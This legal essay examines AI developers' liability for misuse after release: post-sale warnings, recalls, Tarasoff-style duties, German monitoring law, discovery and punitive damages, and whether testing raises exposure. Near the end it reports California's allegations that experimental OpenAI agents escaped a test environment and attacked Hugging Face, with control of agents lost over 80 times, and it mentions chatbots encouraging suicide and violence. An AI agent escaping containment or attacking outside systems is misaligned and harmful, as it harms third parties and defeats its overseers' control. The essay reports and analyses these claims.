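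An attacker's persistence can reverse that conclusion. Suppose each attempt is independent and the attacker would have kept trying until he succeeded or reached 100 attempts. Even with the filter, he would have had a 63% chance of succeeding, so the filter would probably not have saved the victim. The odds are about even at 69 attempts. Data showing that misuse rises over repeated attempts can therefore help the plaintiff prove that misuse was foreseeable, but it also gives the developer evidence that a determined attacker would have succeeded anyway. The plaintiff's best answer is to propose a safeguard that limits repeated attempts, such as suspending an account after several blocked requests.

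## What must a developer do if misuse grows after release?

American courts generally judge a design by what its maker knew, or should have known, when it sold the product. But a safeguard that cost too much at release can become worthwhile later because more people attempt misuse. In the earlier invented example, a $45 million filter avoided only $9.5 million of harm a year at the lower injury rate, so a careful developer could leave it out. If attempts then grew fivefold and nothing else changed, the filter would avoid $47.5 million a year. The design would still have been acceptable at release, so a person hurt after the increase would have to base a claim on the developer's conduct after release.

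### Warning after the sale

The leading case on warnings after sale concerns sudden brake failures in Buick's 1953 cars. Dealers began to see them within weeks of the launch. Buick, a division of General Motors, traced most of the failures to a faulty seal. It gave dealers thousands of free repair kits and had them fix any affected car that came into the shop, but nobody told the owners. "It was a hush thing," a dealership's assistant service manager testified. In January 1954 he moved a customer's Buick, forgot that its brakes had failed, and crushed a mechanic's leg.

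Edwards (1959), in *Comstock v. General Motors Corp*, wrote for Michigan's highest court that a maker who discovers a hidden, life-threatening defect shortly after launch must promptly warn buyers, even if it built the product carefully. General Motors argued that a warning would have changed nothing because the owner already knew his brakes had failed. Edwards replied that an earlier warning would probably have led him to repair them before they failed. The duty to warn buyers could therefore protect a mechanic who had never bought a Buick. A developer that tells a few partners about a weakness but not its other customers is in much the same position as General Motors.

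The American Law Institute later set out the duty in section 10 of its product liability Restatement. A seller is liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would have warned, which is the case when all four of these conditions hold:

1. The seller is aware, or ought to be, that its product could well cause serious harm.
2. The seller can identify the people it might warn and can reasonably assume they are unaware of the risk.
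3. A warning can reach those people effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

In *Lovick v. Wil-Rich*, Cady (1999) adopted section 10 for Iowa in a case about a farm cultivator whose raised wing fell on a farmer. Wil-Rich had received its first report of such an accident in 1983, ten years before this one. By 1987 it knew that a competitor was warning owners of a similar machine. It put a new label on its own machines from 1988 but didn't start notifying existing owners until 1994. A jury awarded about $2 million. Cady ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury to consider the difficulty of finding and reaching owners. In his view, the burden of warning can change radically once a maker no longer controls the product.

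In *Cover v. Cohen* (1984), Judge Meyer of New York's highest court wrote that whether a seller must warn about a danger after a sale depends on how serious the danger is and how many incidents people have reported. One confirmed case of a model giving real help with a biological weapon might therefore be enough to require a warning, while a milder harm might require one only after many reports. The case concerned a Chevrolet that had shot backwards and crushed a pedestrian. General Motors had sent its dealers a bulletin about the car's throttle 13 months after delivering the car. Meyer held that the bulletin could not be used to show that the design was defective at delivery, but that it could be relevant to whether the company should have warned people later.

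According to the Restatement's commentary, constant monitoring of products in use is usually too burdensome to require, but a seller with good reason to suspect a serious risk may have to investigate. A misuse trend measured before release gives a developer such a reason.

Not every state accepts the duty. Cordy (2001), in *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company*, adopted section 10 for Massachusetts and noted that most of the courts he surveyed used some reasonableness test. He also noted that a federal court had predicted Nebraska would recognise no such duty. Courts also disagree about whether the product must have been defective from the start. The commentary to section 10, which the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire has quoted, says that it need not have been, but Michigan's highest court has taken the opposite view. The difference could matter for AI because not all growth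 in misuse comes from a defect that existed at release. A newly discovered way round a model's safeguards was present at release, like the weak seal in the Buick. But if the only change is that more people attempt misuse, no hidden defect has come to light, and a plaintiff would do better under the Restatement than in Michigan.

### Repairing or withdrawing the product

American courts are much more reluctant to make a seller recall or repair a dangerous product than to require a warning, even though a warning leaves the product in use. Under section 11 of the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive under a statute or regulation specifically required the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily, and in either case only if it then acted unreasonably. The commentary explains that makers would face incalculable costs if every safety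 improvement obliged them to recall older models, and that government agencies are better at gathering the information needed to decide when a recall is needed. Bexis (2024), who writes from the defence side, surveys decisions from dozens of states and concludes that there is no such claim as failure to recall.

In Michigan, the court that had decided *Comstock* refused to extend it to repairs. *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc* (Riley, 1995) concerned a metal-bending press that crushed a worker's thumb 22 years after it was sold. The trial judge had told the jury that a maker who learns of a design defect after sale must take reasonable steps to correct it. Riley rejected that instruction and ordered a new trial. She feared that evidence of later improvements would distort the jury's view of the original design, and that companies would hesitate to develop safer machines if each improvement could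 support a lawsuit over the previous model. She also reasoned that a maker who should have known about a bad design at the time of sale is already liable for it, so a further duty adds little. That reasoning applies to a developer that measured a misuse trend before release, but it doesn't help someone hurt by growth that nobody could have predicted.

*Comstock* and *Gregory* are therefore consistent, because *Comstock* concerns warnings and *Gregory* concerns repairs. Michigan's legislature has since restricted warning claims in *MCL 600.2948*, but the statute says that these restrictions do not limit the duty of reasonable care after a product has left the seller's control. According to the State Bar of Michigan, an appeals court relied on that provision to revive a claim about a seller's conduct after sale.

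California, where many leading AI companies have their headquarters, is harder to classify. Bexis counts it among the states that reject a duty to recall, but the decision he quotes concerned a medicine whose risks a federal agency was already studying. The state's standard jury instructions support such a duty. *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025), by the Judicial Council of California, sets out a negligence claim for failing to recall or retrofit a product that the defendant discovered to be dangerous after selling it. It refers to danger in a "reasonably foreseeable" use, whereas the Judicial Council's instruction on warnings, *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025), covers products "used or misused". A developer could therefore argue that only the duty to warn extends to misuse. However, courts normally expect makers to plan for foreseeable misuse, so the difference in wording would probably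 not be enough to support that argument.

The usual arguments against recalls are weak for a hosted model. The developer doesn't have to find owners, collect machines or pay mechanics, and it can apply a new filter to every user at once. It still has to weigh the value of the legitimate use the filter would block, a comparison juries already make in design cases. Riley's opinion also leaves room for a different result. She noted that some courts had imposed a duty to repair where the maker had assumed one or had a special, controlling relationship with the product's owner. One of her examples was a helicopter company that had begun replacing old rotor blades and failed to finish. The press maker had made only two service calls and sent about thirty mailings, which she found insufficient. A developer that runs the model on its own servers has far more control over its product than the press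 maker had.

### Does each update count as a new sale?

A plaintiff may not need to establish a duty to recall if the developer is still distributing the product. A chatbot subscriber gets access each month, and the developer chooses which version she uses. If a court treated each month's supply, or each new version, as a new distribution, it would apply the ordinary design-defect test, based on what the developer knew on that date. In the fivefold example, leaving out the filter would have been reasonable in the first version and a defect in a later one. The Georgia court's remark about Snap's updates in *Maynard* supports this approach.

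Running a service is continuing conduct, so a developer has to take reasonable care for as long as it runs the service. Arguing that it sold the subscription once and has merely kept the service running since then would therefore not help the developer much against a negligence claim, though it would help against a product claim.

The more serious objection is that a developer that fixes one weakness should not have to defend its whole model again because of the fix. If it did, it might delay useful repairs, which is the effect Riley feared. A court could limit its review to the parts that the update changed, but then a developer could protect a dangerous feature by leaving it alone. It would be better to ask whether the developer knew of the danger when it issued the update and could reasonably have dealt with it then. (The EU's new Product Liability Directive addresses updates expressly.)

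### Hosted, built-in and open-weight models

Three arrangements for supplying a model show how differently the four conditions of section 10 can apply.

The developer of a hosted model can usually meet the first two conditions, because it sees at least some of the misuse and has contact details for most account holders. According to JD Supra, Pennsylvania limits the post-sale duty to warn to products whose buyers the maker can feasibly reach. The state's highest court recognised the duty for a helicopter maker, and a federal judge declined to extend it to the maker of a snow thrower. A popular chatbot has more users than a snow thrower, but its developer can contact them more easily than a helicopter maker can contact pilots. Sending a notice is almost no burden. The main drawbacks are that people ignore warnings when they receive too many, and that a detailed description of a weakness may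 help attackers.

When another company builds the model into its own product, the developer knows that company but often not the people who use the product. In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the maker of a ventilator's motor had no post-sale duty to warn the ventilator's users of a fire hazard. A developer could cite that decision by analogy if sued by someone who used a business customer's app. The argument is less persuasive if the developer failed to warn the business itself, which can respond to a warning by changing its instructions to the model, adding a filter or switching to another model.

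Telling the business may not be enough, however. In *Cover*, Meyer wrote that whom a maker must warn depends partly on how reliable an intermediary is and whether it has an interest in staying silent. A company that has just launched an AI product may not want to tell its customers that misuse is growing. The developer might then have to contact users directly where it can, or require the business to pass on the warning if it wants to keep its access.

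An open-weight developer cannot see how people use their copies, so it relies on outside researchers and news reports to learn of misuse. It also cannot find everyone who has a copy. The plaintiff in the Massachusetts case bought a 1966 snow blower second-hand in 1982 and lost four fingers to it six years later. Cordy held that the maker owed him no warning, because he belonged to a group too large and scattered to identify. People who receive copies of an open-weight model from someone else are in a similar position. But a developer can, at very little cost, post a notice where people download the model. The lower court in the snow blower case had suggested that an urgent danger to many people might require a maker to warn second-hand buyers over the internet.

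Users' ability to alter an open-weight model also affects design claims more than warning claims. Under *Robinson*, a maker in New York is generally not liable for a design that someone else has substantially altered. But in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals held that a failure-to-warn claim can survive such an alteration. A teenager's hand had been caught in a meat grinder after his employer removed its safety guard, and Hobart knew that many buyers removed the guards. Other New York courts have since applied the decision to machines with disabled safety devices. A publisher of model parameters that learns of a new and easy way to remove safeguards might therefore have to tell the businesses that rely on them, even though it would have a defence to a design claim about the altered copy.

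### When the user is the wrongdoer

The third condition is the hardest to meet in misuse cases. According to the Restatement's commentary, the people who receive a warning must be in a position to reduce the harm. The owner of a Buick with failing brakes wants to repair them, but a man who uses an image editor to humiliate his former girlfriend already knows he is harming her. Telling him that the feature can produce humiliating images might even encourage him. A warning therefore does little against deliberate misuse unless it reaches someone else who can prevent the harm.

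A business customer is often the best person to warn, even when the danger is well known. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation*, the Second Circuit reviewed the jury's verdict in the meat grinder case after New York's highest court had answered the legal question. It distinguished between telling people about a danger and telling them how to avoid it. Everyone may know that a meat grinder is dangerous, but a new worker may not know that guards exist and that he can ask for one. Most businesses likewise know that people misuse AI, but they may not know that misuse through a particular feature has doubled or that a better filter is now available. The self-harm figures for Fable 5.1 suggest how useful such a warning could be, because the consumer app's instructions were associated with far better behaviour in long conversations than the bare model showed.

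The *Liriano* decision also makes it easier to prove that a missing warning mattered. Hobart argued that nobody had shown the employer would have heeded a warning. The court held that when an omission is wrongful because it tends to cause the kind of injury that occurred, the defendant must produce evidence that the omission didn't cause the injury. Under that approach, a developer that failed to warn a hospital about growing attacks on its AI agents would need some evidence that the hospital would have ignored the warning. A plaintiff who wins may still recover little from the developer. In *Liriano*, the jury attributed only 5% of the companies' liability to Hobart and 95% to the employer that removed the guard.

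Likely victims can sometimes protect themselves too, if warned. When a model becomes much better at finding weaknesses in a common program, the developer can privately warn its maintainers. But a woman whose photograph a stranger may alter next week cannot prevent it, and a general announcement would only frighten her. The developer can usually identify individual victims only once it knows something about the person threatening them, and by then it may be better to warn the police.

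### A dangerous product and a dangerous person

Section 10 covers warnings about the product, such as a warning that a feature has become easier to misuse, but not warnings that a particular user is planning an attack. American law generally imposes no duty to control another person, or to warn that person's victims, unless there is a special relationship.

The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly held Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone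 must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the facts, this could mean warning the victim or calling the police. The legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

A chatbot company resembles the therapist in that people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. But the company has no patient in its care in the usual sense, and there is no established professional standard for predicting violence from chat messages. It also has far more users than a therapist has patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users will attack somebody this year, and that a monitoring system flags 90 of them along with 0.1% of everyone else. The system would flag about 100,000 harmless people, and only about one alert in 1,100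 would concern a future attacker. If human reviewers could clear 99% of the harmless people without missing an attacker, about one in 12 of the remaining alerts would concern a future attacker.

If developers had to report every automatic alert, they would send the police huge numbers of reports about innocent people and discourage users from discussing their troubles. The case for a duty to report is much stronger when a reviewer has read a serious threat against a named person. The claims about the Tumbler Ridge shooting are therefore closer to *Tarasoff* than the Florida State University suits are. OpenAI staff allegedly wanted to notify the police in the Tumbler Ridge case, while OpenAI says it could not have known the Florida State gunman's plan.

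Plaintiffs may also cite *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), in which a woman sued the owner of a modelling website for not warning her about two men who used it to find victims. The federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, but it did not decide whether the company owed her a warning. The law firm WSHB overstates the decision when it describes it as recognising a limited duty to warn where a platform knew of a specific danger.

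A developer that runs a hosted model can also close a dangerous user's account. On 13 April 2026, San Francisco judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep one such account closed. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the account holder's former girlfriend accused him of using ChatGPT to harass her. She alleged that the chatbot had fed his delusions, written false clinical reports about her that he sent to her family and colleagues, and encouraged him to threaten to kill her. He had been arrested in January on four felony counts, but a court found him unfit to stand trial, and he was later released from a mental health facility. Kahn's temporary order ran until a hearing on 6 May and required OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs.

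According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account under a mass-casualty weapons category in August 2025 and deactivated it. The complaint alleges that a safety team member reviewed the account the next day, when its logs already included the names of people the man was targeting, and restored his access. The woman says she later reported the abuse and OpenAI did nothing. OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. The two sides disagree about what the company knew and when, which is probably the most important fact for any damages claim.

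The order is weak evidence that OpenAI was liable. Kahn issued it at an emergency hearing, and OpenAI had already suspended the account, so complying required little of the company. But the case shows why a court might require less evidence to order a suspension than to order a report to the police. A mistaken report may bring armed officers to the user's door, while a mistaken suspension temporarily takes away a useful tool, which the developer can restore. Suspension also protects people less than a report does, since a determined person can open another account or use an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw.

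### Germany's duty to keep watching

German law requires more of a maker after sale. Under section 823 of the German Civil Code, the general negligence provision, courts have developed a duty for makers to monitor their products in use and respond to dangers that appear. This duty is separate from the monitoring and incident reports that EU safety regulation requires. A maker is liable only if it was at fault.

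The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, extended the duty to other companies' accessories in its *Honda* decision of December 1986. A rider had died after his motorcycle, fitted with another manufacturer's handlebar fairing, became unstable at high speed. The court held that a manufacturer may have to watch for dangers from combining its product with such accessories, and warn about them. New York's rule is narrower. *In the Matter of Eighth Judicial District Asbestos Litigation* (Abdus-Salaam, 2016) required a maker to warn about a combination with another company's product when the maker's own product needs the other one to work as intended. The fairing would probably fall outside this rule, since a motorcycle does not need one. By the same reasoning, a German court could expect an AI developer to watch what happens when people connect its model to popular outside tools,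 while a New York court might require a warning only about tools the model needs to work as intended.

In its care-bed decision of December 2008, the court ruled against an insurer that wanted a manufacturer to pay for refitting electrically adjustable beds. The insurer had supplied the beds to patients, and they turned out to be dangerous. The court reasoned that a manufacturer must do what is necessary to protect people from the danger, but that this doesn't normally include repairing the product for free. It also reasoned that this insurer knew about the problem and could act on it.

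But the court also said that a maker may have to do more than warn when users cannot judge the danger properly, or when there is reason to think they will knowingly disregard the warning and endanger other people. The second situation fairly describes deliberate misuse, although the court was discussing product safety in general and did not consider users who want to cause harm. If German courts apply the principle to such users, the developer of a hosted model could have to add a safeguard or withdraw the feature where section 11 of the American Restatement would require nothing without a government order. The same principle would apply to an open-weight developer, who would have fewer ways to comply.

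## Does measuring misuse increase a developer's exposure?

A developer that monitors misuse, before or after release, creates records that an injured person's lawyers will want to see. In a hypothetical case, a company's testers find in March that misuse succeeds 2% of the time at a feature's old input limit and 20% of the time at a longer one. They also find that a filter cuts the higher rate to 1%. A manager replies that adding the filter would delay the launch, and in May the company releases the longer limit without it. In September a user exploits the feature to injure a stranger, who sues the company.

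### From the test log to the jury

American procedure gives the plaintiff broad access to the company's files, usually after her case survives a motion to dismiss. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side demand unprivileged material that is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case, and California's state courts are similarly generous. Her lawyers can ask for the March results and the manager's reply, and they can question the testers under oath. A judge can keep dangerous details, such as working attack methods, out of the public file. (European courts have traditionally ordered much less disclosure, which the new Product Liability Directive partly changes.)

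The company cannot shield the results from disclosure in a lawsuit by copying in its lawyers. Privilege covers communications made to get legal advice, not the underlying facts, and the separate protection for material prepared for litigation does not cover ordinary pre-release tests. Some companies have asked courts for a separate privilege for honest self-criticism. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to apply one to a shipowner's routine safety reviews, because it thought companies had enough other reasons to do them.

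Deleting the results would be worse, because a company must preserve evidence once it can expect a lawsuit. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from an opponent, a federal judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable. State attorneys general sometimes invoke this duty before they sue. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* describes one such warning, a letter about an OpenAI agent that had hacked another company.

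At trial, the March results would show that the company knew of the danger, so it could hardly call the misuse unforeseeable. The filter test would show that a safer design existed and worked. Strong evidence of carelessness can also make causation easier to prove. Ramakrishnan observes that judges tend to be lenient about causation when a defendant's fault is clear, as the court was in *Liriano*.

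Raw test data is less useful to the plaintiff without an expert to explain it, and she may struggle to find one. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the independent testing groups. Some of these founders probably still own shares in their old employers, and the groups depend on the developers for access to models. An internal message that anyone can understand, like the manager's reply, may therefore hurt the developer's defense more than thousands of test results.

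Test records can also help a developer. In its answer to the suit over Adam Raine's death, OpenAI relied on what it called thorough testing of GPT-4o, the model he had used, and on a safety scorecard it had published. But a company that makes this argument invites questions about what the scorecard omits. The complaints that Ramakrishnan collects allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before a Google product.

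Disclosure alone therefore favours a developer that never tested, since it has no March results to hand over. A developer that tested has to hand over its results, which mostly support its case if it then added the filter but provide much of the plaintiff's evidence if it shipped without the filter.

### Why a jury punished Ford

Knowledge matters most for punitive damages. Section 908 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts allows them for outrageous conduct, including "reckless indifference to the rights of others". California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have been responsible for the conduct or approved it. This is presumably one reason several complaints allege that OpenAI's chief executive,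 Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

The classic case is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. Ford had crash-tested the design, and an impact at about 21 miles an hour had punctured the standard fuel tank. A tank with a rubber bladder inside did not leak at that speed, and cars with the tank above the rear axle passed at 31 miles an hour.

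The appeals court listed individual fixes costing about $2 to $10 a car, and a combination costing $15.30 that would have protected the tank in much faster collisions. A former Ford executive testified that top management had approved production knowing about the weakness and the cheap fixes. Ford's own tests thus helped prove both that the car was dangerous and that a safer design was possible, as the March results would in the invented case.

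The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that amount. The original punitive award, about 50 times the compensation, would almost certainly fail today because the US Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution permits few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation.

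In 1973, Ford sent the federal safety regulator a cost-benefit analysis in response to a proposed rule about fuel leaks. This document is the source of the popular story that Ford calculated it would be cheaper to pay for burn deaths than to repair the Pinto. Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected that story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The analysis covered a year's sales of cars and light trucks by the whole industry, about 12.5 million vehicles, and it dealt with rollovers, whereas Grimshaw was injured in a rear-end collision. Ford put the cost of the proposed change at $137 million and the benefit at $49.5 million. Its value of $200,000 for each life came from the regulator and was not an estimate of what Ford would pay in lawsuits. The trial judge did not let the plaintiffs use the document to support punitive damages.

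The correction does not clear Ford, because the jury also had a 1971 internal review that recommended postponing fuel-tank protection until 1976 to save $20.9 million. The appeals court held that the jury could find that Ford showed conscious disregard by deferring cheap fixes for a danger it had measured.

*Grimshaw* puts developers in a difficult position because negligence law calls for weighing costs against injuries, but jurors may be appalled to see that comparison in writing. For *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi presented mock jurors with cases about car companies. A cost-benefit analysis did not protect the companies from punitive damages, and those that had put a higher value on life tended to face larger awards, apparently because jurors used the higher figure as a starting point.

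A developer that left out a $45 million filter because it would have prevented only $9.5 million of harm would still be much better placed than Ford. If the jury accepted those figures, it should find neither negligence nor a design defect, and so would have no reason to punish the developer. The manager's reply in the invented case is more dangerous because the manager weighed safety against a launch date without trying to estimate the harm. The company's best answer is that its tests did not measure injuries, so they are weaker evidence than a crash test would be that managers knew people would probably be hurt.

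Punitive damages are harshest for a developer that tests a feature and releases it, but a developer that stops testing can also face them. Rinkerman's slides for lawyers, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026), list cases where a company knew of an increased risk and failed to conduct adequate safety studies. A developer that sees one alarming result and cancels the remaining tests could fit that description.

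### Fixes made after an injury

If the company in the invented case adds the filter in October, a month after the attack, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 prevents the plaintiff from using that change to prove negligence, a design defect or the need for a warning. Without such a rule, companies might hesitate to repair a product while a lawsuit was pending. But she can use the change for other purposes, such as to show that a filter was feasible if the company disputes it, or to contradict a witness who testifies that the feature was already as safe as possible. A company can keep evidence of the filter out more easily if it concedes that it could have added one and argues only that the cost was too high.

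California's state courts are less protective of developers. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's rule against using later safety measures as proof of fault does not apply to strict product liability. The jury could therefore hear that the manufacturer had switched to a stronger metal for a gearbox after an accident. The coordinated ChatGPT cases are in a California court, so OpenAI has an additional reason to argue that ChatGPT is not a product. If it succeeds, only negligence claims will remain, and the plaintiffs will generally be unable to cite its later safeguards as proof of fault.

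The federal rule also protects only measures taken after the plaintiff's own injury. If the company had added the filter in August and removed it before the September attack, she could tell the jury about both decisions. Developers of hosted models change them constantly, so many of their fixes will come after one person's injury and before another's. Several federal courts also distinguish a repair from the investigation that led to it. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), an appeals court allowed the jury to hear about a stress test that Bell had run after a crash. A developer that reruns its misuse tests after an incident should expect the plaintiff to see and use the results, even if evidence of the resulting filter is inadmissible.

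The rule on later fixes helps developers that repair their products, including one that ignored its own tests until someone was hurt, but it doesn't help a developer that never finds the problem.

### Publishing the results

A developer that publishes its misuse tests warns its business customers and makes it harder for a plaintiff to accuse it of concealment. Publishing also gives plaintiffs evidence before any court orders disclosure. OpenAI's 2025 admission that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations helps the company against a claim that it later hid this weakness, but it also proves that the company knew about it.

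The risk is greater if the company described the product as safe while it was measuring the misuse. State consumer protection laws forbid deceptive statements to customers, and attorneys general can often enforce them without proving that any particular person was injured. The question is then whether the company's public claims matched what it knew.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They filed separately in their own state courts, but they share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). None of their allegations has yet been proved. The states allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, while ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence, fed delusions and gave dangerous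 medical advice. They also say that whistleblowers and internal critics had alerted the company, that some safeguards were easy to bypass, and that OpenAI rushed out releases without enough testing. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports the allegation most relevant to measurement, that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

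The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI says it has built age-specific protections, including parental controls, and will keep strengthening them. Fortune notes that all the alleged incidents may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. That timing could matter for an order about future conduct, but it is a poor defence to penalties for earlier statements.

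A developer that tests its model and then releases it is most exposed to these claims, because its private results can contradict its advertising. Publishing the results prominently would make the developer harder to accuse of deception, although a person injured by the product could still use them to prove a design defect. A developer that does not test avoids these claims only if it says nothing about safety. Telling the public that its model is carefully tested would be deceptive.

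Candour about trade-offs can also be used against a developer. When the Iowa attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced her suit, she quoted a recent interview in which Altman said "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports her reply that the attorneys general refuse to accept that. Altman had loosely described the comparison that the risk-utility test requires, and Bird used his remark much as popular accounts use the Pinto analysis.

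Florida's suit, filed in June 2026, combines deception and tort claims. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence, gross negligence and strict liability among the suit's ten counts. The suit repeats the allegation about a one-week evaluation and, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, cites a later admission by OpenAI's preparedness team that the process was "squeezed". If that is accurate, Florida is using a frank internal review of a past mistake as evidence of that mistake.

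Testing can itself injure people. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) covers a suit that California filed on 16 November over a July incident in which experimental OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards for its experiments, used a test environment with exploitable flaws, and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In an August letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) had already quoted the company's own account of the incident against it, including its statement that the agent ran without the filters used in released products.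 Testers often need to remove safeguards to learn what a model can do, so removing them is only weak evidence of carelessness. The allegation that OpenAI did not check that the test environment was sealed is stronger.

### Would it be safer not to test?

Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. A company that finds a danger creates evidence that its product can cause harm and that the company knew this, which exposes it to punitive damages as well as compensation. Companies already have market reasons to avoid bad news, and lawsuits add to them. Makers of drugs and cars have the same incentive, but regulators can require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable requirements for AI, and he considers the problem especially serious for AI because the public depends on a few companies to discover what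 their models can do.

He does not think strict liability would solve the problem. A company would still want to avoid evidence of culpability, because such evidence would increase punitive damages and probably awards for pain and suffering. It would also have more reason to avoid learning that its model had caused an injury, because proof of causation would bring it closer to automatic liability. Under negligence, by contrast, a company's lawyers can at least tell its managers that careful testing will help its defence.

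The earlier filter example shows how strong the incentive could be. At the higher injury rate, the feature causes $100 million of harm a year without the filter and $5 million with it, and the filter costs $45 million. The table adds invented figures for the share of harm that victims are compensated for, and assumes that a jury doubles the damages owed by a developer that knew. It ignores the cost of testing, which is small.

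| Developer | Filter | Share of harm compensated | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and fixes | $45 million | 10% | $0.5 million | $0 | $45.5 million |
| Tests and ships | $0 | 60% | $60 million | $60 million | $120 million |
| Does not test | $0 | 30% | $30 million | $0 | $30 million |

Once it has tested, the developer saves $74.5 million by installing the filter, so the law gives it a strong reason to act on the results. But its costs would have been lower still if it had not tested. Not testing stops being the less expensive choice only when victims of the untested feature recover more than 45.5% of their losses. Ramakrishnan's argument therefore depends on how easily people can win against a developer that did not test, and three features of the law make that easier than it may appear from the argument.

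Courts hold makers responsible for dangers they should have known about, a standard called constructive knowledge. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court applied the same principle to a company that markets a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. One developer's publication can therefore raise the standard for the others. Anthropic described in 2024 how misuse grows with input length, so a competitor that extends its input limit cannot easily claim that the danger was unknowable. But constructive knowledge normally supports compensation, not punishment, so a developer that did not test keeps some advantage over one that did. Constructive knowledge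 also helps a plaintiff less when nobody has published the risk.

Releasing an untested feature can also be negligent in itself, as many of the complaints about GPT-4o assume, but causation is difficult to prove. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose argument Ramakrishnan discusses, points out that the plaintiff must show that proper testing would have prevented her injury. If the model is still available, her experts can run the missing test, and a 20% success rate for attempted misuse would be good evidence that the developer would have found the problem. If the developer has withdrawn that version, her experts may be unable to run the test.

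Courts sometimes respond to missing evidence by shifting the burden of proof. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. The California Supreme Court required the motel to disprove causation, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A plaintiff could similarly argue that a developer deprived her of evidence by neither testing nor keeping records.

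Ramakrishnan would go further where a model behaves in a plainly unacceptable way, such as encouraging a user to kill himself. He would let a jury infer negligence from the behaviour alone, because the developer must either have missed a serious risk it should have detected or have released the model despite knowing about it. Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) similarly proposes that courts treat a system's safety architecture as evidence of how careful its makers were. Under either approach, a developer would gain less by not testing, since the evidence would exist anyway. Ramakrishnan's inference works less well for deliberate misuse, because a model that a skilled attacker can misuse once in a thousand attempts has not obviously malfunctioned.

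A legislature can answer the argument most directly by making testing compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report such risk.

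New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 made it largely follow California's approach, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Only public authorities can enforce either statute, but an injured person could cite a breach as evidence of carelessness.

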